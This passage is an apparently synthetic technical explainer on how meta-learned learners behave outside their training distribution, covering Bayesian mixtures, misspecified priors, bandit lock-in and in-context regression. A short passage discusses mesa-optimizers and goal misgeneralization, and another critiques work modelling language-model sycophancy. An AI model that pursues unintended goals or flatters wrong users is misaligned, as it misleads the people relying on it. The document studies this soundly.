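# How meta-learned learners behave on tasks outside their training distribution

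## What is a meta-learned learner, and when is a task outside its training distribution?

Meta-learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system on many related tasks so that it learns new ones faster. The result is a learner, whereas ordinary training produces a solution to one problem, such as a classifier that separates photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) extends the cat-and-dog example to many species with only ten photographs each, too few to train a standard classifier properly. Telling cats from horses takes much the same skills as telling cats from dogs (find the animal, trace its outline, compare the noses), so a system trained on many such pairs can learn a new pair from a handful of photographs. In reinforcement learning, where an agent acts, receives rewards and has to learn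 which actions lead to rewards, this approach is called meta-reinforcement learning.

A meta-learned learner adapts quickly because training on many tasks has given it a task prior, a set of expectations about which tasks are likely. It needs little data because it only has to narrow down the possibilities that this prior leaves open. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) describe a trade-off in which the learner adapts from less data at test time but needs more data during training and may generalize less well to other tasks.

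### The outer loop and the inner loop

Beck and colleagues illustrate meta-learning with a robot chef. Every home kitchen has its own layout, with much of what the robot needs hidden in cabinets and drawers. Learning from scratch in a customer's home would take too long, and could be dangerous because an untrained robot acts almost at random. So the manufacturer trains the robot beforehand in many kitchens. The robot adapts quickly to each kitchen by searching, cooking and remembering where things are, which is called the inner loop. A slower process, called the outer loop or meta-training, adjusts the robot's parameters across kitchens so that it searches and remembers better next time.

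A robot with enough practice might open the drawer beside the stove first, because the cutlery was usually there. In a kitchen where the cutlery hangs from a rail, this habit wastes time, and the outer loop can't correct it because it has stopped running by then.

In the formal version a task $M$ is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for which state follows which action, and a reward function. The outer loop looks for parameters $\theta$ that maximize

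$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\sum_{M}p(M)\;\mathbb{E}\big[G_{K+1}+\dots+G_{H}\mid M,f_\theta\big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the inner loop, which turns experience into behaviour. It gets a trial of $H$ episodes on each task, $G_k$ is the discounted reward from the $k$-th episode, and $p(M)$ is the probability that training draws task $M$. The objective leaves out the first $K$ episodes, so the agent can explore in them without lowering the objective. If $K$ is zero, every early mistake lowers it, and the learned exploration is more cautious. Because the objective is an average over tasks weighted by $p(M)$, a task with zero probability under $p(M)$ has no influence on $\theta$.

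### How a recurrent agent, MAML and a transformer adapt

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used a recurrent neural network as the inner loop. At each time step, the network receives the state of the environment, its own last action, the resulting reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It then updates its hidden state and chooses an action. The hidden state carries over between episodes of the same task and resets when a new task begins. A conventional reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the weights slowly in the outer loop. The weights are then frozen, and the agent stores what it learns about a new task in its activations. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) proposed much the same design. A learner like this, which has frozen weights and adapts only through memory or context, is a black-box meta-learner.

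Duan and colleagues tested RL² on multi-armed bandits, where each arm gives a reward with its own unknown probability and the agent has to divide a fixed number of pulls between trying arms and using the best one. With five arms and 100 pulls, the network collected an average reward of 78.7, against 78.3 for the Gittins index, a hand-designed rule that is optimal for a closely related problem. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network averaged 438.9, against 463.7 for the index. The same network matched the index when the researchers trained it to imitate that rule, so the shortfall probably came from the outer loop's optimization rather than from a limit on what the network could represent.

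MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, keeps an ordinary learning algorithm in the inner loop and meta-trains its starting point. In the account that Beck and colleagues give, the agent collects data $\mathcal{D}_0$ on a new task with its initial parameters $\phi_0$, estimates from them the return $\hat{J}$ that its policy $\pi_{\phi_0}$ earns, and takes a gradient step:

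$$\phi_1=\phi_0+\alpha\nabla_{\phi_0}\hat{J}(\mathcal{D}_0,\pi_{\phi_0})$$

The outer loop then collects a second batch $\mathcal{D}_1$ with the adapted policy and moves the starting point:

$$\phi_0'=\phi_0+\beta\nabla_{\phi_0}\sum_{M}\hat{J}(\mathcal{D}_1,\pi_{\phi_1})$$

MAML is the standard example of a gradient-based meta-learner. Its second gradient passes through the first step, so training moves the starting point towards weights from which one step of learning helps a lot, whether or not the unadapted policy already scores well there. MAML's weights keep changing at test time, and it has to finish whole episodes before it can update, whereas RL² can change its behaviour after a single reward.

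A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can learn from examples in its input without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the training that produces this ability as a repeated cycle: clear the context, draw a task, generate a sequence from that task, and take a gradient step that lowers the network's prediction error on the sequence. They trained small transformers and small recurrent networks this way, using coins with different biases as the tasks. Large language models are trained without an explicit set of tasks, but Genewein and colleagues treat them as implicitly meta-trained on a rich, unspecified distribution of text sources. They concede that this makes it hard to say what counts as a substantially new task for these models.

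### What a fully trained learner approximates

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, worked out what a memory-based learner becomes if meta-training succeeds completely. Let $P(M)$ be the probability with which training draws task $M$, and $x_{<t}$ the observations so far. For a system that does not know which task it faces, the best prediction of the next observation is the Bayesian mixture

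$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_{M}P(M\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid M,x_{<t})$$

The mixture averages the tasks' predictions, weighting each by the task's posterior probability, which is proportional to the prior $P(M)$ times the probability of the data under that task. Suppose the tasks are coins and every bias is equally likely before any flips. After $t$ flips with $n_H$ heads, the mixture's probability of heads on the next flip is $(n_H+1)/(t+2)$. For example, it is 4/6 after three heads in four flips.

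The network learns to predict the mixture without computing a posterior. Coins that favour heads produce more than their share of the training sequences that begin heads, heads, tails, in the proportions that Bayes's rule prescribes. Minimizing average error on the fourth flip therefore moves the network's prediction towards the mixture. The network only needs to carry forward a summary of the past. For coins, that summary is the number of heads and the number of tails. In general, it is the learner's belief state, its running estimate of which task it is in. For an agent that acts, the counterpart to the mixture is the Bayes-optimal policy, which chooses actions to maximize expected reward given the same uncertainty about the task.

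Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, checked this on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks whose optimal solutions they could calculate. The trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the optimal agents. Their internal states also largely corresponded to the Bayesian ones, though some networks seem to have kept distinctions that the optimal agent discards, such as the order in which heads and tails arrived. Mikulik and colleagues say the result requires that the network can represent the optimal policy and that training converges to it. Both conditions held on these small problems, but they warn that either may fail on larger ones.

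Even when both conditions hold, training makes the learner approximate the ideal predictor only on the training distribution. If $\xi$ is the distribution of sequences that training generates and $\pi$ the network's predictions, the network's average excess error over the ideal predictor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\pi)$, which is zero only when the two agree. This average is taken over $\xi$, so a sequence that $\xi$ never generates adds nothing to the loss, whatever the network predicts for it. Ortega and colleagues therefore claim the match only for the more probable sequences. They say that for combinations of input and memory that never came up in training, accuracy depends on how well the network generalizes. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (2020) concludes that a fully learned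 adaptation procedure has no performance guarantee on out-of-distribution inputs.

So a meta-learned learner can fail on an unfamiliar task in two ways. The network may stop matching the Bayesian predictor, or it may still match it but the prior excludes the true task, in which case the posterior will give that task zero probability no matter how much data the network sees.

### Which tasks count as outside the distribution

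Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define an out-of-distribution task as one for which

$$p_{\text{train}}(M)=0\quad\text{and}\quad p_{\text{test}}(M)>0$$

When tasks vary continuously, a task can have probability zero and still count as inside the training distribution. If training draws coin biases uniformly between 0 and 1, for example, any exact value, such as 0.37, has probability zero. It therefore makes sense to count a task as inside the distribution if it lies in the distribution's support, meaning that training can draw tasks arbitrarily close to it. Genewein and colleagues make the same exception, and reserve the phrase "substantially novel" for tasks that require behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the training mixture. Other papers differ in how strictly they define "outside the distribution".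 *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025), for example, evaluates agents on a test distribution that differs entirely from the training one. A task with a tiny but positive training probability is a borderline case, since a finite training run may never have included it.

"Outside the distribution" also covers changes of very different severity, which Wang and colleagues' bandit experiments help to distinguish. They trained most of their agents on two-armed bandits whose payoff probabilities add up to one, so pulling either arm gives information about both. In the uniform version, the first arm's probability can be anything from 0 to 1. It is 0.1 or 0.9 in the easy version, 0.25 or 0.75 in the medium version, and 0.4 or 0.6 in the hard version. One further version draws the two arms' probabilities independently. The researchers froze each agent's weights and tested it on every version.

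The mildest change is to present **the same tasks in different proportions**. An agent trained on the uniform version and then tested only on easy bandits sees only tasks that could have appeared in training. Its prior is inaccurate but does not rule out the true task, and by Xiong and colleagues' definition the task is not out of distribution. For an ideal predictor over a countable set of tasks, the total extra loss on task $M$ is at most $-\log P(M)$, where $P(M)$ is the task's prior probability. This bound is finite exactly when $P(M) > 0$.

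A learner may still cope with **new parameter values inside the trained range**, even though these can have zero probability in training and so count as out of distribution under the formal definition. Agents that had only seen payoffs of 0.1 and 0.9 did about as well on the 0.4 and 0.6 bandits as agents trained on those bandits, and sometimes marginally better.

Other tasks have **values beyond the trained range**. Agents trained on the hard version generalized relatively poorly to the other versions, even though a wider gap between the arms makes the better one easier to identify. This result is only suggestive, because the hard version was also the hardest to learn, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this contributed. Robotics experiments better separate the effect of the trained range from that of training difficulty. *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains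 a simulated ant on tasks with two parameters, each between −3 and 3, and tests it on tasks with parameters between −5 and 5. Xiong and colleagues divide the target speeds of a simulated running cheetah into six bands, from fast backwards to fast forwards, then train on one band and test on another.

A task may also have **a new structure**, so that no setting of the familiar parameters describes it. When Wang and colleagues moved agents from linked arms to independent ones, pulling one arm no longer gave information about the other. Performance suffered, possibly because the learned strategy relied on that information. The reverse move is less harmful in principle, because a strategy learned on independent arms doesn't rely on anything that is false of linked ones. Those agents still did worse than agents trained on linked arms, because they didn't use the link. Xiong and colleagues go further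 and transfer agents from matching a target speed to running as far as possible in one direction, which changes the form of the reward. They also transfer agents between the cheetah and an ant, which changes the body, the observations and the available actions.

Finally, the task may stay the same while **the lifetime or the density of reward** changes. How much exploration is worthwhile depends on how much time remains to use the results, so a learner's exploration habits reflect the length of its training trials. Longer trials are not always harmful. Mikulik and colleagues show that networks trained on 20 steps still behaved sensibly over 30. Reward density affects how much the agent can learn from each step. Xiong and colleagues built two forms of a navigation task with a hidden goal on a circle. In the dense form, the reward is the negative distance to the goal, so every step gives information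 about the goal's direction. In the sparse form, the reward is zero until the agent comes close. They did not train on one form and test on the other, but an agent used to the dense form would lose this information about direction until it came close to the goal.

Any of these changes can occur in the environment's dynamics or in its reward function. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) separate the two using a grid world where they can shuffle the layout of the cells independently of each cell's reward. They argue that training on a given set of reward functions encourages an agent to learn a narrow prior over rewards. They also expect changes in reward to remain a problem, because new environments are becoming easy to generate but anticipating every objective that someone may set is still difficult.

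An agent with a narrow prior over rewards in effect has a narrow prior over its possible purposes. This matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimizer" for a learned system that is itself an optimizer, and they warn that its objective may differ from the one that guided its training. Designers of meta-learned learners deliberately aim for something like this, since they want the trained weights to contain a second learning procedure. The result may not fit the definition fully, because a network can store good responses in advance and do little searching when it runs. Wang and colleagues found that the second procedure can differ starkly from the one that produced it. In one task, an agent trained with a model-free algorithm, which learns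 the value of actions without modelling their consequences, made choices in a pattern that neuroscientists usually take as a sign of model-based planning, though the researchers note that other interpretations are possible. On a task outside its training distribution, such a system may simply act incompetently, which is called capability misgeneralization, or it may competently pursue a goal that nobody intended, which is called goal misgeneralization.

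## What does Bayesian theory predict when the task prior is wrong?

If meta-training succeeds completely, the learner matches the ideal Bayesian predictor for its training tasks, and its behavior on an unfamiliar task depends on the prior. If the prior gives the true task some probability, however small, enough evidence will usually correct the error. If the prior gives it none, the learner grows certain of the familiar task that fits the data least badly. A learner that also chooses actions has a further problem, because its beliefs determine which evidence it collects.

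### When the prior includes the true task

Suppose observations come independently from a distribution $q$, and two candidate tasks $M_1$ and $M_2$ predict the distributions $p_1$ and $p_2$. Each observation multiplies the odds between the tasks by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. In the long run, therefore,

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{P(M_1\mid x_{1:t})}{P(M_2\mid x_{1:t})}\;\longrightarrow\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_2)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_1)$$

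Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, used as an average penalty per observation. The prior odds add a fixed amount to the logarithm, which shrinks to zero when divided by $t$ as $t$ grows. Since the penalty is zero only for a correct prediction, the true task eventually has a higher posterior probability than any task that predicts something different.

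For example, a learner might give a fair coin only a one-in-a-million prior probability of being fair, and otherwise believe that it lands heads 70% of the time. Each flip then raises the natural log of the odds that the coin is fair by 0.087 on average. These log odds start at about −13.8, so the learner considers the two possibilities equally likely after roughly 160 flips.

This condition, that the prior puts at least some probability on the truth, is informally called a "grain of truth". Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, point out that meeting it guarantees little on short tasks. Their example is a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a new reader leaves. A prior that takes 160 readings to correct is no use there, and meta-learning is meant for short tasks like this.

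One of their simulations shows how a wrong prior hurts performance. It has 20 arms, ten pulls and 16 possible tasks, each with its own best arm. Four of the tasks are common (probability 9/40 each) and the other twelve are rare (1/120 each). The agents use Thompson sampling, which draws one task at random from the posterior and takes the best action for that task. With the correct prior, the agent usually starts on one of the four arms that are best in the common tasks, and its first pull hits the best arm about 20% of the time. With a uniform prior over the same 16 tasks, the first pull hits it only one time in 16, or about 6%. The uniform prior gives every task some probability, so the agent can still recover from a bad first pull, but it has only nine pulls left.

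### When the prior excludes the true task

The same formula applies when neither candidate is true, but both penalties are positive and the odds move towards the task with the smaller penalty. Robert Berk proved the general result in 1966. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states it, beliefs concentrate on the parameters in the prior's support that minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence to the true distribution.

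Suppose a learner allows only two coins, with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7, but the actual coin is fair. The penalties are 0.223 and 0.087 per flip, so after 100 flips the odds typically favour the 0.7 coin by a factor of about 800,000. The learner is then almost certain that the heads probability is 0.7, which is false. It is this certain because the 0.7 coin fits the flips much better than the 0.2 coin, even though neither fits well.

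The closest training task here is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the true task, which may not be the one with the nearest parameters. If the true probability of heads is 0.1, a coin at 0.01 is numerically nearer than a coin at 0.2, but the 0.2 coin has a much smaller divergence (0.037 nats against 0.144), because the 0.01 coin gives very low probability to an outcome that happens one time in ten. A meta-trained learner should therefore tend to settle on a training task that gives reasonable probability to what it observes, even if another task resembles the true one more closely on average.

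Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to very flexible models and worked out how quickly the posterior concentrates. Their conditions include a finite minimum divergence and enough prior probability near the closest point. They also found that a regression that wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the right curve. Misspecification therefore does little harm when the closest available task leads to the right predictions or actions, as it sometimes will.

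The learner can't discover by updating that its task prior is wrong. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) observe in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that a Bayesian agent expects to converge on the truth and assigns probability zero to the data on which it would fail to.

Berk's theorem leaves open what happens when several models tie for closest to the true distribution. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) studies selection among such competing explanations, which it calls "narratives". For example, suppose a learner considers only two heads probabilities, 0.3 and 0.7, but the coin is fair. The log-odds between them follow a symmetric random walk, so the learner keeps swinging indefinitely between near-certainty in one value and in the other.

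Exact Bayesian updating is not always the best response to a bad set of models. In *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025), a learner with a different updating rule approaches the closest mixture of its models rather than the closest single model. In the paper's example, an agent wrongly assumes that diet and sleep are independent causes of health. A mixture of independent distributions can be correlated, so the non-Bayesian learner reaches the right answer, unlike the Bayesian one. Similarly, a mixture of 60% of the 0.7 coin and 40% of the 0.2 coin predicts heads exactly half the time, but a Bayesian posterior converges on the 0.7 coin alone. A network that departs from the Bayesian ideal outside its training distribution could therefore do better or worse than that ideal.

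### An agent that chooses its own evidence

Berk's theorem assumes data that don't depend on what the learner does. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, dropped that assumption. If $\sigma(a)$ is the fraction of the time that the agent has taken action $a$, its beliefs concentrate near the tasks that minimize

$$\sum_a \sigma(a)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_M(\cdot\mid a)\big)$$

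where $Q(\cdot\mid a)$ is the true distribution of results for action $a$ and $Q_M(\cdot\mid a)$ is what task $M$ predicts. An action that the agent rarely takes has almost no weight in the sum. The closest task therefore depends on behaviour, which in turn depends on the task that the agent believes it is in.

Suppose an agent playing a two-armed bandit assigns prior probability 0.5 to each of two tasks. The arms pay with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in the first task, and 0.1 and 0.9 in the second. The real arms pay with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7, so the second arm is slightly better.

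A success on the first arm multiplies the odds of the first task by 9, and a failure divides them by 9. On the second arm, the effects are reversed. Both arms are therefore equally informative about which task the agent faces. The agent has no reason to pull an arm just for information, so the Bayes-optimal policy is greedy and pulls the arm with the higher success rate under the more probable task. The agent breaks ties at random.

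Let $k$ count the results that favoured the first task minus those that favoured the second, so that the odds are $9^k$. The agent's whole lifetime is then a random walk in $k$:

- When $k$ is positive, it pulls the first arm. The count rises with probability 0.6 and falls with probability 0.4.
- When $k$ is negative, it pulls the second arm. The count falls further with probability 0.7 and rises with probability 0.3.
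- When $k$ is zero, it picks an arm at random. The count rises with probability $(0.6+0.3)/2=0.45$ and falls with probability 0.55.

A walk that starts one step from zero, and steps away with probability $u$ and back with a smaller probability $d$, ever returns to zero with probability $d/u$. From $k=1$ the agent therefore stays positive forever with probability $1-0.4/0.6=1/3$, and from $k=-1$ it stays negative forever with probability $1-0.3/0.7=4/7$. Each time the walk is at zero, it leaves for good on the side of the worse arm with probability $0.45\times\frac13=\frac{21}{140}$ and on the side of the better arm with probability $0.55\times\frac47=\frac{44}{140}$. Otherwise it comes back and the same chances apply again. Hence

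$$P(\text{worse arm forever})=\frac{21}{21+44}=\frac{21}{65}\approx 0.32$$

In about a third of lifetimes, an agent that acts optimally by its own prior settles on the wrong arm and never leaves it, growing more confident as it continues. The count rises by 0.2 per pull on average, so another 100 pulls typically move the odds by a factor of $9^{20}$, about $10^{19}$. The agent collects 0.6 per pull but expects 0.9. A separate surprise test could detect this gap, but the posterior only compares the two tasks with each other, and the second task fits a 60% success rate on the first arm even worse.

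The answer does not depend on the factor of 9. Training tasks with reward rates of 0.51 and 0.49 would produce the same 21/65, though the learner would become certain more slowly. Randomized exploration hardly helps either. Under Thompson sampling, the walk has slightly different step probabilities near zero, and the same kind of calculation gives 0.317 instead of 0.323. The extra exploration comes from doubt about which of the two tasks is true, and that doubt disappears within a few steps.

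Adding the real task to the prior would eventually make this agent switch arms. If that task had a prior probability of one in a million, a greedy agent stuck on the first arm would need roughly 50 more pulls, on average, before switching. But including the true task in the prior is not always enough for an agent that acts. Suppose the real arms had expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.95, and the prior gave that pair one chance in a million. As long as the agent pulls the first arm, it sees exactly what its favoured task predicts, so the true task never becomes more probable. Trying the second arm loses 0.8 in expected reward if the favoured task is right, and has a one-in-a-million chance of gaining 0.05 per pull. Even an agent that plans ahead would need a lifetime of more than ten million pulls to make that worthwhile.

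Economists call such a resting point a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept that Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014). The agent's behaviour is optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the closest fit to the data that this behaviour produces. The bandit has two such equilibria. The agent pulls the first arm and believes it faces the first task, or pulls the second arm and believes it faces the second. The concept restricts beliefs about actions the agent doesn't take only through the agent's set of models.

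### Locking in, settling correctly or switching forever

Lock-in is one of three possible outcomes. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classified the outcomes for a Thompson sampler with two arms, two models and normally distributed rewards. When the two models recommend different arms, the outcome depends on which model better fits each arm's data on average. They say the classification carries over to other rules that act on a posterior, so we can apply it to the greedy agent above, keeping its two known tasks and changing only the real payoffs.

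When the real payoffs are 0.6 and 0.7, pulling either arm produces evidence for the task in which that arm is better. Dai and colleagues call this the self-confirming regime, and the early results determine which task the agent ends up believing in. When the payoffs are 0.6 and 0.3, both arms produce evidence for the first task. The agent always ends up believing in that task and pulling the first arm, which is the right choice even though the belief is false.

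If the real payoffs are 0.3 and 0.4, each arm produces evidence against the task that recommends it, so the agent keeps switching between the arms and never settles on one. Pulls of the first arm lower the count by 0.4 on average and pulls of the second raise it by 0.2, so the two balance when the agent pulls the first arm one third of the time. Esponda and colleagues show that the frequency of actions can converge in this way even where the actions themselves never do. A third of the agent's pulls go to the worse arm indefinitely and it learns nothing lasting from them, though from outside it might seem to be exploring.

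In both the first case and the last, the gap between the arms is 0.1 and the expected loss grows in proportion to the length of the lifetime, but the failures look very different. Dai and colleagues also analysed larger sets of models. They found that, under mild symmetry assumptions, the conditions for endless switching among all the models become harder to meet as the set grows, so beliefs should more often narrow to one model or a few. If this carries over to meta-learners, a learner trained on many tasks would more often settle on one belief, or switch among a few, than keep switching among all of them.

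Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply the equilibrium theory to language models in *Epistemic Traps*. They treat sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, as the behaviour of an agent whose world model doesn't separate approval from accuracy. The agent gets approval when it agrees, and takes that approval as evidence for its world model. They report that experiments on six model families reproduce the patterns they derived, and conclude that safety depends on an agent's prior beliefs rather than on the size of its rewards. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Their theorem about long-run behaviour assumes a Bayesian learner with a fixed set of world models, whose actions become optimal given its beliefs, and a language model could show the same pattern of behaviour without learning in that way.

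### How much reward a slightly wrong prior can cost

Between a correct prior and one that excludes the truth lie priors that are only somewhat wrong. Simchowitz and colleagues measured the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two priors assign to any one set of tasks. It runs from 0 for identical priors to 1 for priors with no tasks in common. If tasks really come from a prior $P$ and a Thompson sampler uses $P'$, then over $H$ steps

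$$\text{expected loss}\;\le\;2H^2\cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,P')\cdot B$$

where $B$ bounds the gap between the best and worst action's mean reward in any task. The comparison is with a Thompson sampler that has the correct prior, which may itself be far from optimal.

The bound contains the square of $H$ because errors accumulate in two ways. At any step, a Thompson sampler with the wrong prior can choose differently from one with the correct prior only to the extent that their posteriors differ. That difference, averaged over the histories that the correct prior produces, is at most twice the distance between the priors. The chance that the two lifetimes diverge within $H$ steps is therefore at most $2H\cdot\mathrm{TV}$. A lifetime that diverges can lose up to $B$ at every step, or $HB$ in total.

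With a distance of 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 2 at a horizon of 10, where the maximum total reward is 10. At a horizon of 100, the bound is 200 but the maximum total reward is only 100, so the bound rules nothing out. At this distance, the bound is informative only for horizons below 50.

Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a bandit on which the loss does grow as about $\frac12H^2\cdot\mathrm{TV}$, a quarter of the upper bound, so this weakness doesn't come from a loose proof. The bandit has one good arm hidden among a very large number of poor ones, plus a special arm whose payoff reveals where the good one is. With a small probability $\epsilon$, the special arm is itself the best. The wrong prior differs from the correct one only in leaving out that possibility. A Thompson sampler never pulls an arm that its prior rules out as the best, so with the wrong prior it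 never pulls the special arm and searches the others with little chance of finding the good one. With the correct prior, it tries the special arm with probability $\epsilon$ at each step until it learns where the good arm is, and then collects nearly the full reward until the end. The result requires many more arms than steps, a long horizon, and a TV distance between the priors well below $1/H$.

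Longer lifetimes don't always repair such an omission. The usual performance guarantees for Thompson sampling assume a diffuse prior, which makes the agent try every action often enough. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) notes that an agent is likely to explore the best action too little if its prior underestimates the chance that this action is best. In the worst case, the loss per step never vanishes.

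The bound for Thompson sampling doesn't transfer directly to meta-trained learners, because meta-training pushes them towards the Bayes-optimal policy. The proof requires an agent whose choices shift gradually with its posterior, whereas an agent that always takes the single best action can switch abruptly. A simpler argument bounds the loss for the exactly optimal policy. If rewards lie between 0 and $B$, changing the prior from $P'$ to $P$ changes any fixed policy's expected total reward by at most $HB\cdot\mathrm{TV}$. The policy that is optimal for $P'$ can lose this much, and the policy that is optimal for $P$ can gain this much, so the loss is at most $2HB\cdot\mathrm{TV}$. With $B = 1$ and a distance of 0.01, the bound is 0.2 at a horizon of 10 and 2 at a horizon of 100. An optimal agent would also do well on the hidden-arm bandit, because it would pull the special arm first for the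 information.

Both bounds are uninformative when the supports are disjoint. The distance is then 1, so the bounds become $2H^2B$ and $2HB$, but no agent could lose more than $HB$. Total variation distance also can't distinguish small errors from large ones. A prior that puts all its probability on payoffs (0.9, 0.1) is at distance 1 from one that puts it all on (0.89, 0.11), although the same arm is best under both. It is also at distance 1 from a prior that puts all its probability on (0.1, 0.9). Kullback–Leibler divergence is sensitive to such differences, but the theorems that use it describe where beliefs end up, not how much reward the agent loses. For the bandit with real payoffs of 0.6 and 0.7, finding that loss required analysing the random walk directly.

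### Evidence that the prior rules out

Everything so far assumes that the learner's tasks could have produced the data, even if only rarely. Suppose instead that in each of the two known tasks, one arm always gives a reward and the other never does, with a different arm giving the reward in each task. The agent pulls the first arm, gets a reward and becomes certain that it is in the first task. It pulls the same arm again and gets nothing. Both tasks now assign the history probability zero, so the posterior under Bayes's rule is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

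Bayes' rule does not define a posterior when the prior gives the observed history zero probability, so the theory handles this case by convention. Esponda and colleagues exclude it by requiring that the agent's models can generate every observation. Kleijn and van der Vaart likewise consider only cases where the denominator in Bayes' rule is positive. Simchowitz and colleagues allow the posterior to be any distribution after such a history and suggest reverting to the prior by default.

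Agents that all follow Bayes's rule wherever it applies can still behave very differently, depending on how they handle results their prior treats as impossible. With real payoffs of 0.6 and 0.7, an agent that returns to its prior after each impossible result keeps switching and pulls the worse arm on about 41% of its turns indefinitely. An agent that keeps its last defined belief never switches after the first result, and in 45% of cases it stays on the worse arm for its whole lifetime. If the payoffs the agent assumes are 0.999 and 0.001, every history is possible, and the agent locks on to the worse arm in 21/65 of lifetimes, as before.

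A trained network still has to produce some output here, but its training loss never covered such histories, so the output depends on its architecture and the details of its training. In practice, this starts well before the evidence becomes impossible. Under the task that pays 0.9, a record of 60 successes in 100 pulls has a probability of less than one in a trillion, so no realistic amount of meta-training would include it. The close match that Mikulik and colleagues found was on histories that their training tasks could readily produce. In the two-armed example, the first few pulls are ordinary enough for a network to follow the theory closely, and they usually decide which arm it settles on. There is less reason to trust the theory about what the network does hundreds of pulls later.

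*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how networks depart from the Bayesian prediction when that prediction is still defined. Genewein and colleagues trained recurrent networks and transformers to predict binary sequences whose bias changes abruptly at hidden points, then changed the rule that placed those points. One group of networks had learned a prior that favours changes at the halfway mark, the quarter marks and so on. These networks predicted the new sequences slightly better than the exact Bayesian algorithm for that prior, and the ones that had matched the algorithm best in training seemed the least robust. Networks trained on a second prior stayed close to the exact algorithm for it. All the architectures lost accuracy on sequences longer than the 256 steps they had trained on, but LSTMs (recurrent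 networks with gated memory cells) lost the least, with or without an added memory stack.

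## What do in-context learners do when the examples fit no task they were trained on?

The coin tasks differ only in how often the coin lands heads. Regression experiments allow bigger changes, because researchers can train a transformer on one family of functions and show it examples from another. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, set up the version that later work builds on. For each training sequence, they drew a new weight vector $w$ with 20 random entries and a series of random inputs $x$, and gave the network each input followed by its output $w\cdot x$. The network had to predict each output from its input and the earlier pairs, and could only do well by working out $w$ from those pairs.

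The squared error was scaled so that always answering zero would give an error of 1. Twenty examples are enough to determine $w$ exactly, and the network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The network was trained on 32 million weight vectors, but even the best of these would have given an error of about 0.2. So the network was fitting a new function, although one of the same kind as those it was trained on.

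The network did less well on inputs of an unfamiliar size. Tripling the size of the inputs raised the error at 40 examples to 0.58, and shrinking them to a third raised it to 0.30. The functions were still linear, so least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, would have made no error. The right function was still one that could have appeared in training, so the task prior did not cause these errors. The network had stopped following least squares, which it matched closely in training.

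Noise in the outputs caused less trouble. The training data contained none, so once a sequence has more than 20 noisy examples, no linear function fits them all exactly and Bayes's rule gives no posterior. The network still followed least squares closely for most context lengths. It also showed the jump in error that least squares shows when there are about as many examples as weights.

Garg and colleagues also trained a transformer on functions computed by small random neural networks with 100 ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They then tested it on linear functions. Its error was 0.34 after 20 examples, 0.05 after 50 and 0.01 after 100. This may not show the transformer learning a new kind of task, because linear functions are closely related to the ones it was trained on. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\frac12(z+|z|)$, every function in the training family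 is a linear function plus a weighted sum of absolute values, and the two parts are equally large on average. A linear function is the special case where the second part cancels. A training function could in principle be arbitrarily close to linear, but this would hardly ever happen.

A better test uses functions that no member of the training family can match. A learner that only chooses among trained functions will stop improving once it reaches the error of the best one, while one that learns the new function will keep improving.

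### Choosing between trained families

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers of the same size on mixtures of function families. One mixture was half dense linear functions, which use all 20 inputs, and half sparse ones, which use only two. Given 16 examples from a function of either kind, the network trained on this mixture did about as well as one trained on that kind alone, so having to identify the family barely reduced its accuracy. Networks trained on only one kind did badly on the other, even though both kinds are linear.

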